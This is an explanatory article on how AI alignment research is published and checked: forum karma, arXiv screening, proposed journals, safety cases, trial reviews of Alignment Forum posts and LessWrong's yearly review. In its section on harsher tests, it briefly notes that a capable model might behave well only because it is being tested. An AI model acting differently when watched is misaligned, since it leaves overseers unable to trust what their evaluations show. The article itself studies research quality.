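# Critique-a-thons and peer review as quality control for AI alignment research

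## How alignment research is published and checked

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people want, and how to tell whether they do. Some of it consists of experiments on current models. The other large part, conceptual alignment research, is theoretical, mathematical or philosophical and does not rely mainly on such experiments. Only some alignment research is peer reviewed, meaning that other researchers competent in its subject assess it. Much of the rest appears as forum posts, preprints and company reports that no editor or referee has checked. Since 2021 people in the field have tried to add checking through trial reviews of forum posts, paid public evaluations, reviewed conference proceedings, a journal, and critique-a-thons. Critique-a-thons are time-limited events where participants write critiques of proposals for making advanced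 AI safe and judges award prizes for the best critiques.

There is a peer-reviewed literature on AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two scholarly indexes in November 2023 and ended up with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. They warned that their method missed a good deal of research. Safety research often appears first on preprint servers, AI companies publish their own, and LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are "central platforms" for some communities.

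### Where the work appears

LessWrong is a public discussion site where anyone with an account can post. Its team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical alignment research and restricted who could post there. By 2021, according to the forum's guide *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Only 50 to 100 members could post without review, and they could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. From August 2021, non-members could submit work directly. Their submissions appeared on LessWrong immediately, and within three days they learned whether the Forum had accepted them. Refusals came with at least one sentence of explanation. Administrators could consider the reaction on LessWrong when deciding. This process resembles the screening a journal editor does before sending a paper to referees, and it did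 not require anyone to check a submission's argument.

Readers can see the checking only through comments and karma, the score that a post, comment or user gains from votes. Trusted users' votes count for more. On the scale in the wiki page *Vote Strength*, a strong vote counts for one point from a newcomer, six from a user with 1,000 karma and sixteen at the top. The site's guidance is to upvote what you want to see more of, so a high score is good evidence of interest but weak evidence that a proof is right. Readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a comment can have high karma even if many readers disagree with it. In *Would it be possible to add a forum-wide search/sorting option for comments*, one user asked for a way to find such comments, which the user considered a good source of unfamiliar arguments.

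Some checking happens privately, before publication. A commenter on *Idea*, a post about founding an open-access safety journal, observed that many safety researchers already get peer review by passing their drafts around. Readers learn of this review, at most, from a line of thanks. The 2026 post *An Alignment Journal*, which announced a new reviewed journal for the field, thanks Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and David Duvenaud for their feedback, but any objections they raised remain private.

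Preprints are papers that researchers post before, or without, peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Hundreds of volunteer experts screen arXiv submissions. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, they quickly check that a paper is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper is posted. An essay from the research institute Data & Society describes this screening as less "peer review" than "career review", a quick look at whether the author knows the field's literature and methods. Readers can see the paper and its earlier versions, but not the moderator's check.

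In October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice for computer-science surveys and position papers, which must now be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The technology news site The Decoder reported that AI tools had made such papers easy to mass-produce and that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks. Ordinary research papers are exempt. But a conceptual alignment paper that argues for a position may now need acceptance at a reviewed venue before it can appear on arXiv, which is awkward because few reviewed venues want such work.

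AI companies also publish research posts, safety policies and system cards (documents that accompany a new model and report how it performed in tests) on their own websites. Staff check these before publication, and the company decides whether anyone outside checks them too. Readers see the finished text and can seldom repeat tests on a model the company has not released.

The large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, come closest to ordinary scientific practice. Several anonymous reviewers assess each paper before the organisers accept or reject it, and some conferences post the reviews online. Review is lighter at workshops, which are smaller meetings often held alongside a conference. Most workshops are not archival, meaning authors may still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference.

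Some alignment research is a poor fit for conferences. The 2021 forum post *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gave two examples of work that is hard to get accepted there: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an analysis of how training could produce a model with goals of its own, and *Logical Induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Its author expected NeurIPS reviews to be useful but doubted that they would focus on alignment as most alignment researchers would. Five years later, in *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of the new journal described much the same gap for careful work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark.

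### Four jobs of peer review

Peer review does at least four jobs, and people who argue about its value often have different ones in mind. Reviewers catch errors, such as a gap in a proof. They improve the text, for example by asking for a missing comparison. They accept or reject papers, which filters what other people read. Acceptance also certifies quality to outsiders who cannot judge the work, such as a civil servant or a university hiring committee. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, point to a lack of consensus on what review is for, which makes its success hard to measure.

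Forum discussion is most useful for selecting posts. Votes and promotions sort them every day, and LessWrong users vote again on older posts once a year. But this sorting depends on which posts get attention, and the founders of the new journal warn that trends and hype can misdirect attention.

Commenters also catch errors, sometimes within hours, but they have no duty to check a post. A referee agrees to read a particular manuscript and report to the editor, whereas commenters choose what interests them, so a long technical post may attract nobody who could find its mistake. Improvements to the text are similarly not guaranteed. Authors can revise a post after criticism, and they can get help with drafts if they know people able to give it.

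Forums are weakest at certifying quality. Promotion to the Alignment Forum means something to people in the field, but few outside it would know what a karma score of 200 means. The journal's founders concede that forums and preprint servers are faster than conferences and journals, but say this generally comes "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy".

### Review before and after publication

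Journals and conferences mostly review papers before publishing them. Reviewers report on a manuscript, the editor or organisers decide, and the authors revise it or submit it elsewhere. According to Aczel and colleagues, a journal paper typically waits several months for evaluation, and a full cycle of rejection and revision can take years. Single-blind review hides the reviewers' identities from the authors, and double-blind review also hides the authors' identities from the reviewers.

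Aczel and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "open peer review". In transparent review, the journal publishes the reviews, the editor's decision letters and the authors' replies. *Meta-Psychology* posts all of these as they occur, whereas *Collabra: Psychology* posts them only for papers it accepts. In signed review, the authors learn who the reviewers are. Signing may make reviewers more careful and conflicts of interest easier to spot, but it may also make a junior researcher reluctant to criticise a powerful one. In a field as small as alignment, that worry applies just as much to comments made under real names.

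In post-publication review, reviewers assess work that is already public, and their assessments appear beside it but don't affect whether it is published. Review of preprints can work this way. It is quick and could draw on a very large pool of reviewers, but Aczel and colleagues note that the public rarely takes part. Some established journals, such as *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, invite comments on an article and print them with it. A good thread under a forum post is similar, except that nobody invited the commenters or made sure that they included the relevant experts.

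### Safety cases without referees

A lack of review matters more once other institutions build on the work. Safety cases are the clearest example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and since 2024 alignment researchers have adapted the idea to advanced AI models.

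Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, list thirteen documents on alignment safety cases, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research, AI companies and others. None of the work they cite on the subject had gone through formal peer review. They think the field's short timeframes are the likely reason.

The three authors call their list illustrative, and two of its entries are company policies (from Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that journals would not normally referee, so it cannot represent alignment research as a whole. Still, the list includes influential work. Both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, take their definition of a safety case from two of its papers.

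Feakins and colleagues, writing from the field of safety engineering, found faults that a referee from that field could have raised. An influential 2024 preprint by Joshua Clymer and colleagues recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report cites this recommendation. But the designers of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them. In a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two, although a core purpose of the notation is to supply that link. The alignment researchers might be able to defend these choices, and a referee could have asked them to do so before publication.

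### The argument for harsher tests

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment claims need harsher testing than ordinary machine-learning results, and that standard peer review would not provide it. The argument rests on two differences.

One difference between alignment papers and ordinary machine learning papers is that alignment papers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when users push it or conditions change. An ordinary paper shows that a system can do something, and a high score is good evidence of that. When an alignment paper reports a score of 99.9%, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score, because a safety claim has to rule out those cases.

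The other difference is which outcomes count. Machine-learning papers usually report average performance, which hides rare failures even when one could be catastrophic. A capable model might also behave well only because it is being tested, so a pass is less reassuring than it would be for an aircraft part. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that evidence should become more stringent as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. The aviation figure does not carry over, since alignment has no base rates from which to compute one.

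Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but all four were about robustness or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so such testing was their topic. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

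Ten papers is a very small sample. When none of ten papers has a feature, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true share, still extends to 27.8% (z²/(n + z²), with n = 10 and z = 1.96). Navaie infers that independent verification cannot be common in the field, which seems plausible, but only one person coded the papers. The measure is also strict, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that has yet to be done. The pilot coded no ordinary machine-learning papers, so it cannot show that alignment research does worse than the rest of machine learning.

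Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles, with stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, keep a light record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs a red-team report and either independent replication or adversarial verification. Claims used to justify deployment or government decisions must meet nearly all of the code's requirements. Researchers with dangerous or confidential material can show it to vetted outsiders instead of publishing it.

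Most of this goes beyond ordinary peer review, in which a referee reads the paper. Navaie wants somebody to rerun the experiment or attack the result, and suggests published critiques, replication bounties and "break-it" contests to encourage this. Grading the required evidence by stakes is sensible and spares most forum posts a heavy burden, but stakes change. A theoretical sketch can end up in an international report, as happened with safety cases, and somebody then has to notice that it needs stronger evidence.

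### Open discussion as review

When the Alignment Forum launched in October 2018, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. They wanted to coordinate a large number of researchers who worked in different organisations and on very different approaches. With the internet available, they thought a forum was a more promising way to develop good standards and methods, because it could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. The 2021 guide names the features they had in mind: immediate publication, easy linking, and distributed rating of quality. It glosses the last of these as "peer review", which suggests that the forum's comments and votes serve as the review.

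Others in the field doubted that referees added much. In the comments on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a researcher with a few peer-reviewed physics papers recalled that the only useful feedback from the process was about a typo. The thread of *Idea* includes the blunter view that preprints are good enough, that readers can generally judge quality from the articles, and that reviewing and editing take time away from research. Studies of refereeing give these doubts some support, having found that reviewers often disagree with one another and miss major errors.

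The weakness of open publication is that it assumes readers can judge the work themselves. A specialist can judge an alignment paper by reading it, but a government adviser mostly cannot, and open discussion gives the adviser little to go on. Open publication also doesn't guarantee discussion. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that deep feedback can be very hard to get for work that appears only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum.

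The safety-case papers offer evidence for both sides. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt criticised the whole approach on Redwood Research's blog and argued that companies should publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues recognise his criticism as part of a long-standing debate among safety engineers, so he raised a serious objection a year before their paper did, without a referee. But the advice about risk cases appeared in a public preprint in 2024, passed into the International AI Safety Report, and was still there when safety engineers disputed it in 2026.

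## The 2021 journal proposal and the first trial reviews of forum posts

In January 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed that the field start its own peer-reviewed journal, in a post titled *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Commenters raised objections about prestige, isolation and speed that any new venue in the field has to answer. Within weeks, the discussion also led to a small experiment in which Shimi and two colleagues reviewed Alignment Forum posts much as referees would.

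### The proposal

Shimi named two problems. Researchers lacked deep feedback focused on alignment, both at conferences and online, and readers struggled to find the work. With no central source of reviewed alignment research, most people followed a few researchers and the Alignment Forum, and could easily stay with the first approach they came across.

He called his solution the Journal of AI Alignment. He preferred a journal to a conference because authors could submit at any time and nobody would have to organise a meeting. The editors would be one person from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. An editor would send each submission to reviewers, including at least one from another area of alignment, and moderate their exchange with the authors until the paper was accepted or rejected.

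Authors would also have to explain why their research was useful for aligning AI, and write a separate document on its information hazards, meaning the harm that spreading the knowledge could cause. Nobody would be anonymous. The journal would publish the reviews with the paper, and both would be free to read.

One of the four objections Shimi expected was that a journal would bring "publish or perish" into the field. He replied that employers and funders create that pressure, and that none of the big alignment institutions was pushing its researchers to publish. One of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept its results private by default. He admitted that this answer holds only while publication in the journal isn't tied to jobs or grants. That condition is fragile, because the better a journal certifies quality, the more employers and funders will want to use it.

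He answered the complaint that reviewing takes researchers away from research by saying that reviewing is part of belonging to a research community. Reviewing takes far less time than mentoring newcomers, and it leads reviewers to new ideas and collaborators.

Shimi argued that reviewers in a small field can't stay anonymous anyway. By the end of his PhD, so few people knew enough to review his paper in depth that he could identify the ones who did. The main drawback of signed reviews is that reviewers may go easy on a friend's bad paper. Shimi thought this wouldn't matter much because alignment researchers were candid and already criticised one another by name on the forum every day. But a referee may have to recommend rejecting a colleague's paper, which is harder than leaving a critical comment.

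The last objection was that free access would spread dangerous information. Shimi pointed out that paywalls don't keep papers secret, and that a researcher worried about a hazard shouldn't put the work online at all. He did not say what editors should do with the hazard document if they disagreed with the author.

Shimi guessed that one person or a small team could build the website and submission system in six months to a year, after which somebody would have to run the journal, full-time or part-time. He was willing to help design the process and review papers, but he didn't want to build or run the journal himself. The proposal therefore needed a founder, and five years passed before the people behind *An Alignment Journal* announced their project.

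### Prestige, isolation and speed

A commenter whom others in the thread call Ryan thought the idea "fairly bad at the moment" but possibly good in a couple of years. In his view, a journal exists mainly to certify that work is good, which helps a field grow and helps its researchers' careers, but only if people outside the field respect the journal. The large AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI already certified safety papers. A new journal would by default have no more prestige than *Futures* or the AGI (artificial general intelligence) journal, and he thought a paper in either did nothing for the reputation of AI safety.

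Another commenter had seen a weak venue hurt the reputation of the work it published. Some safety researchers assumed that anything in the AGI journal was probably not worth reading, while others recommended it for papers that no "real conference" would take. Ryan also cited the *Journal of Causal Inference*, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which had attracted criticism on Twitter even though causal inference was a more advanced field than AI safety.

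Ryan also thought the conferences were improving. Several had added keywords for AI safety, so authors could expect reviewers who were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. He counted about ten safety papers at such venues in the previous year, and their authors would review under those keywords the next time. He conceded that theoretical work like *Logical Induction* remained very hard to publish and that researchers felt some pressure to write more conventional papers. He thought these drawbacks were worth accepting to belong to a prestigious field.

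Shimi said that this position made sense, but it doesn't really address his two aims, which were to get authors expert feedback and to help readers find papers. An obscure journal could do both if good reviewers took part. Prestige also attracts reviewers and submissions, though, so a journal that ignored it might soon have neither. The founders of the 2026 journal seem to have accepted Ryan's premise, since they say a successful journal would match the prestige of the machine-learning conferences.

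A commenter whom Shimi calls David worried that a separate journal would isolate alignment further from mainstream AI and could hurt careers, because papers in narrow journals count for little on most academic measures. Shimi replied that computer scientists usually publish a preprint, then a conference paper, then a journal article, so authors would lose nothing by using his journal if it accepted extended versions of conference papers. This mostly satisfied another commenter, Daniel, who had shared the worry. But this arrangement does less for papers that conferences reject, which were Shimi's main reason for wanting a journal.

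Journals did little to cause the field's isolation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes how the safety community built its own "parallel universe" for sharing knowledge. A peer-reviewed journal might reduce this isolation if outsiders read it and served as referees, or deepen it if only insiders did.

David also objected that traditional journals are slow. Their articles are often a year or more out of date when they appear, while preprints and conference talks let researchers build on each other's work sooner. Shimi answered that in fields that rely on arXiv, conference papers are also old news by the time of the conference, and a journal that came later would do no extra harm. He also thought reviewers didn't need two months, since they all did the work in the last week. One supporter of the idea suggested booking reviewers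 for a two-hour call in which they would read the paper, clear up each other's confusions and finish the review. Shimi had been thinking of a two-week deadline.

If there had to be a journal, David wanted an overlay journal, which would review papers already on arXiv and leave them there. Shimi liked this because the journal might not need a full-time administrator. A later commenter recommended the journal *eLife*'s new model, which is to review only preprints, publish the reviews and then highlight the best articles. Both are forms of post-publication review, so slow reviews would not delay readers' access to papers.

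Speed matters more to people who expect very capable AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Even an efficient journal would be too slow for such a researcher, because writing the paper itself takes time.

David also doubted that journal reviews would be better than existing discussion. Shimi agreed about private Google Docs, where he thought knowledgeable colleagues gave feedback about as good as a journal's or better. But newcomers had no access to them, and readers never saw the comments. He disagreed about the forum, where comments rarely went as deep. The most useful feedback he had recently seen there came from a review process on LessWrong. It was a review of a paper by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

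One commenter thought no journal could solve the prestige problem, however well its founders timed it. Researchers motivated by existential risk often pick a subject because it is important and neglected, and academics neglect it partly because it has little prestige. Once a subject becomes respectable, these researchers and their funders tend to move on to another neglected one. A journal trying to win academic prestige for their work would therefore always be covering topics that academia doesn't yet value.

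I think this paradox is weaker than it looks.

The paradox applies to prestige among academics, but alignment researchers also need to convince civil servants and funders, who may care less whether a topic is fashionable. Ryan's account of the conferences suggests that subjects can also become respectable while people are still working on them. The paradox is hardest to escape for conceptual work, which had the fewest academic readers to begin with.

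Daniel suggested a textbook, a compilation or an encyclopedia instead, none of which would stop authors from publishing elsewhere. Shimi thought it was too early for a textbook, since researchers working in different directions didn't agree on the fundamentals that would fill the first chapters. Another commenter replied that psychology textbooks routinely present three incompatible theories with good evidence for each.

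The discussion led the commenter whose only useful feedback on several physics papers had concerned a typo to think that peer review could be good if done right. One reason was that a researcher might put in more effort when asked to review a specific work than when given an open invitation to comment.

### Four conditions for starting a journal

Shimi asked Ryan what would have to change for a journal to be worthwhile. Ryan declined to commit himself to a fixed trigger, but said that most of the following should be true:

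- AI safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference researchers did in 2021.
- About three "highly aligned" tenured professors at top-ten universities want to be editors, along with about three "mostly-aligned" tenured professors who have around 10,000 citations each.
- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other top AI journals. He put the number in 2021 at about two.
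- There is more than a 20% chance that another group will create a similar but worse journal within three years.

The first condition is the easiest to check, because bibliographic databases can supply both counts, but the answer will depend on the definition of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search, for example, returned many papers on noise and outliers that Ryan might not have included.

Part of the second condition can be checked too, once a journal has published its list of editors, because anyone can look up a professor's position and citations. Whether those editors are "aligned" is a matter of opinion. The third condition is much harder to check, since conferences and journals don't list the great papers they rejected, and authors who expect rejection may never submit. A survey of authors could give a rough figure, but somebody would still have to judge which papers were great.

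The fourth is a forecast, and whether a rival journal appeared cannot show that 20% was the right number. The forecast also means something different now that the 2026 journal has been announced, because a rival would no longer be the first in the field. Shimi worried less than Ryan about a rival. When a commenter asked whether the publisher Elsevier might start a closed-access journal first, Shimi answered that computer scientists had long favoured open access and that Elsevier wouldn't find the editors or the papers.

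### Tokens for reviews

Shimi also proposed a smaller scheme that didn't need prestige. Researchers willing to review would sign up on the Alignment Forum. An author who wanted a review would spend a token, and an administrator would assign a reviewer. The reviewer would follow guidelines, such as summarising the work, explaining its strengths and problems, and proposing new ideas. Once the people in charge had approved the review, the reviewer would earn a token for a review of their own work.

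To get the system started, long-standing forum users might receive some free tokens. Newcomers could earn one by writing a good distillation, a post that explains existing research more clearly. Shimi imagined that users could exchange about three tokens for personal mentorship. He hoped the scheme would bring public, in-depth feedback to posts that lacked it, and at least some feedback to newcomers who didn't know any researchers to send drafts to.

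Under the scheme, each review transfers a token from the person who requested it to the reviewer, so the total changes only when administrators hand out new ones. If experienced researchers review a lot but seldom ask for reviews, they accumulate tokens and newcomers run out. Distillations would help, since each creates a new token, but every new token also entitles its holder to some reviewer's time.

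One commenter objected that Shimi was confusing feedback with peer review. In the commenter's view, academic review is mainly quality control and its comments tend to be narrow, whereas the feedback that advances a field is more like a suggestion to combine one idea with another. The commenter often went months without reading the forum and then had little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post. They suggested raising money to pay reviewers. The person who had warned about the AGI journal was more encouraging and thought public feedback for newcomers was worth trying as an experiment.

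### The trial begins

The next month, Shimi started an experiment that did not use the tokens. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, posted on 16 February 2021 under his username adamShimi, he announced that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review a range of Alignment Forum posts in depth. They planned to ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually to write guidelines for an official review process on the forum. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it had no official status.

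The three invited people to suggest any research posted on the forum for review. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed five of his own posts for what he called a "come at me bro" review. He wrote that much of the forum's work explores half-formed ideas, and that readers should tolerate loose ends in it. But sometimes an author is confident and wants people to try hard to refute the idea, and he thought readers should then trust the post more if it survives. He would accept "this seems true but not useful" as a valid objection. Shimi had a similar idea of letting authors request a review of polished work and receive a tag showing that the post had been reviewed.

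Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote often about when advanced AI might arrive, recommended reviewing the posts with the most karma, since finding flaws was especially important in work that many people liked. He also asked for a review of his own *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, because it mattered more for people's decisions than a technical post he had suggested earlier. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* became the first post reviewed in the trial.

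### A review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”

An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" means a trillion times as much computing power. Kokotajlo took the figure from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing power developers would need to build it with 2020 knowledge, compared with what was available that year. Her median estimate was 12 OOMs more, meaning a 50% chance that this would be enough.

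Kokotajlo thought the chance should be higher, and described five things that developers might do with that much computing power. OmegaStar would be a game-playing system trained on every game on Steam, the online store, and on internet-scale language tasks. Amp(GPT-7) would be a vastly larger language model that could divide its work among copies of itself. The others would be a simulation of evolution, an engineering system that tested millions of designs in simulation, and a model built up from the best available model of the brain. He argued that readers who found these scenarios convincing should expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

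In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi, Collman and Perret first summarized the post to make sure they had understood it. They then judged the argument granting its assumptions, asked whether those assumptions were sound enough to make it relevant to the field, and suggested further work. Shimi wrote the text and the other two approved it.

The reviewers thought the post made its point if its assumptions were granted. All three found the scenarios worrying but wanted more detail. One of them remembered that people had hand-designed the reward for AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system on which OmegaStar was based. If so, human labour might limit training on thousands of games. They looked it up and found that AlphaStar had learned from records of human play, which removed at least part of the problem, and they thought the post should have explained this. They also asked why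 the language model was GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. The answers were mostly in the works that Kokotajlo linked to, but readers had to search for them.

Their main criticism concerned the post's relevance. They wrote that it relied on the hypothesis that developers could get 12 more orders of magnitude of computing power fairly soon, and that Kokotajlo never defended that hypothesis. From a quick look at Cotra's report, which they acknowledged not having studied in full, they concluded that such an increase would take several hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo's argument was supposed to need only more scale. He had also added that memory and bandwidth would grow by the same factor, but bandwidth improves much more slowly than computing power. They warned that if the hypothesis was false, the post might persuade some readers that transformative AI was further away.

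Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers in the comments on *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* and said he was honoured. He objected that his post did not assume this hypothesis and that he did not believe it, since he expected nothing close to 12 more OOMs any time soon. He argued that if 12 would very probably be enough, then a smaller and more realistic increase, such as six, was more likely to be enough than people thought.

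One reviewer reread the post and admitted misreading it. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie *by* the 12-OOM mark, but the reviewer had understood this as *at* that mark. A journal editor would normally have shown Kokotajlo the review first, and he could have corrected the mistake privately. Instead, the central criticism went online with the mistake, although readers who reached the comments could see the correction.

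The reviewer still didn't see why being shown how to make something with 10¹² dollars should make someone more confident that it can be made with 10⁶. Kokotajlo answered with probabilities. Suppose a reader follows Cotra and gives 50% to the first 12 OOMs, then raises this to 80% after reading the post. If the reader keeps the relative sizes of the possibilities within that range, each grows by a factor of 80/50, or 1.6. For example, a reader who had given 15% to the first six OOMs would now give them 24%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who kept the shape of Cotra's distribution in this way should put the median date for transformative AI in the late 2030s.

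Another participant in the thread showed why this rescaling can go wrong. In a game with two fair coins, you score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. Rescaling the remaining chances gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2, but the right answer is 50% each, because the two coins are independent.

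Kokotajlo pointed out that the news had also ruled out half of the ways to score 1, so ordinary updating still gave the right answer. Both were applying Bayes' rule. If *T*ₖ means that transformative AI first becomes possible after *k* more OOMs, and *e* is the evidence in the post, then

P(*T*ₖ | *e*) ∝ P(*T*ₖ) × P(*e* | *T*ₖ).

Simple rescaling is correct only if the last term is the same for every *k* that remains possible. The other participant thought it wasn't, because one more OOM would be enough only if something radically unexpected happened, and scenarios that need 12 OOMs provide almost no information about that.

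Kokotajlo granted that readers knew something about how the evidence bore on each possibility. But he thought this supported his view, since the case for 12 OOMs applied almost as strongly to 11 and not much less to 10. He also argued that someone who gives 80% to the first 12 OOMs but only 20% to the first six has to put 60% on steps seven to twelve, an average of ten points each, and leave just 20% for everything beyond. He asked why anyone should be so much more confident in 11 OOMs than in 13. The other participant agreed that small increases deserved somewhat more credence than before, though less than rescaling would give them. After several rounds, Kokotajlo said they were making progress but partly arguing in circles, and proposed a call.

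By then, participants in the discussion had found the real gap in the post, which gave no argument for how to spread the probability over the first 12 OOMs. The reviewers had come close to this point when they suggested looking for scenarios that needed a smaller increase. Another commenter raised an objection that the reviewers had not. OmegaStar would train on games that last thousands of steps, but taking over the world might take billions of steps in a far more complex environment, so it could need several more OOMs than Kokotajlo allowed. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might gain power just by persuading people, as politicians do.

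LessWrong users later ranked Kokotajlo's post near the top in the site's yearly retrospective, as reported in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. The organisers also highlighted the trio's review in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. Kokotajlo commented there that he respected the reviewers but felt "some dismay" at seeing their review included.

### The second review and the end of the series

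Shimi, Collman and Perret published their second review, this time written by Perret, on 6 June 2021. It covered *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda by Abram Demski. Shimi had earlier wondered whether agendas were suitable for review, since the reviewable part seemed to be the research behind them. Collman had replied that early review could help where an agenda rests on specific assumptions, but feared it would favour research directions that are easy to justify.

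Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback when none of that feedback can be fully trusted. People learn a language this way, without seeing a complete and correct set of rules. But a system also needs feedback on how to interpret feedback, then feedback on how to interpret that, without end.

Perret thought language was an awkward example of a task with one ideal answer, because it has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and even readers of the same genre disagree. He also noted that the post did not define "feedback" or "process". He thought its last part, a technical test of an approach called recursive quantilizers, belonged in a separate post for a different audience. Demski had explained why his requirements were useful, but he explained why safety depended on them only in a later post. The reviewers were not satisfied with any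 of Demski's three ways to stop the regress, but they accepted this because an agenda is meant to describe open problems.

These comments would mostly have improved the text. The review of Kokotajlo's post had tried to judge whether an argument mattered to the field, which is harder without knowing the work it builds on. The trio had started out asking, among other things, whether any alignment researcher can usefully review any other alignment research. Their experience suggests that a careful outsider can spot missing definitions and unexplained steps, but may misjudge what an argument depends on. Two reviews by the same three people are very little evidence, though, and nobody compared them with reviews by specialists.

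According to the series page, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the aim was to get "a better idea" of what peer review for alignment would look like. The June review appears to have been the last, and the three seem never to have published the guidelines or any overall conclusions. Shimi later joined the AI safety company Conjecture, where he wrote about research that develops through repeated rewriting, including his own. He noted that such work is rarely ready for the "come at me bro" kind of criticism.

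## The yearly review on LessWrong and the dispute over an alignment review

Shimi, Collman and Perret stopped after two reviews, but LessWrong already had its own review, which its team has run every winter since late 2019. The site's wiki describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It covers every subject discussed on the site, including alignment. In January 2023 two team members asked alignment researchers to take part, hoping to learn what a proper review for their field would need. Two prominent researchers replied that they didn't expect much from it, and a long argument followed about who could review alignment research and whether it was worth their time.

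### From nomination to final vote

Each review covers one calendar year of posts and starts about eleven months after that year ends. For 2024 posts, nominations opened on 1 December 2025 and the team published the results on 7 February 2026. A post from January 2024 was almost two years old when it became eligible. The delay lets excitement fade and gives readers time to find flaws.

RobertM, a member of the team, explained the purpose in his announcement of that review, *Are we full of bullshit?* Mathematicians can check proofs and physicists can often run an experiment that rules out a theory, but most arguments on LessWrong have no such test. Machine-learning experiments are fairly easy to repeat, but he wasn't sure how much they reveal about whether or how AI might kill everyone. So he wanted the community to revisit posts it had once been excited about and check whether they still made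 sense.

In the first two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. For the next month, users write reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. The organisers ask for specifics, such as how many people a reviewer has sent the post to and what it helped them understand. Only posts with at least one review reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks. Voters have to skim a post's reviews before they score it.

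The rule requiring at least one review gives people who dislike an unreviewed post a reason not to criticize it, since even a critical review would let it into the final vote. A commenter on the announcement suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards the requirement. Someone replied that any review also puts the post back on the front page, where its admirers may see it and vote for it.

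Another commenter objected that the process is a search for good posts, with little attempt to refute popular ones. They imagined an "anti-review" of posts that were once widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. Someone replied that you can already find these by comparing a post's original votes with its result in the review. But a popular post may also do badly because nobody remembered to nominate it, so a low result is weak evidence that anyone found a mistake.

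### A sample ballot

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. These prices fit the formula

cost = *v*(*v* + 1)/2,

where *v* is the strength of the vote. The first unit of strength costs one point, the second costs two more, and so on. This is a form of quadratic voting, in which strong votes cost disproportionately more than weak ones, so voters save them for the posts they care about most.

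Suppose a voter gives a 9 to six posts, a 4 to fifteen and a 1 to thirty. Her ballot uses 6 × 45 + 15 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 450 of her 500 points, which leaves enough for one more 9. If she adds four more 9s instead, the total rises to 630, and the site scales her votes down proportionately. If it multiplies each vote by 500/630, her 9s become about 7.1 and her 4s about 3.2. Voters can also give negative votes to posts they think are overrated.

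One user complained that only very active readers know enough posts to spend 500 points, which gives them more influence. Vote weighting adds to this imbalance, because in the reviews of 2023 and 2024 the team multiplied each vote by the user's strong-vote power. A newcomer's vote of 9 therefore adds 9 to a post's score, while a vote of 1 from the most heavily weighted users adds 16.

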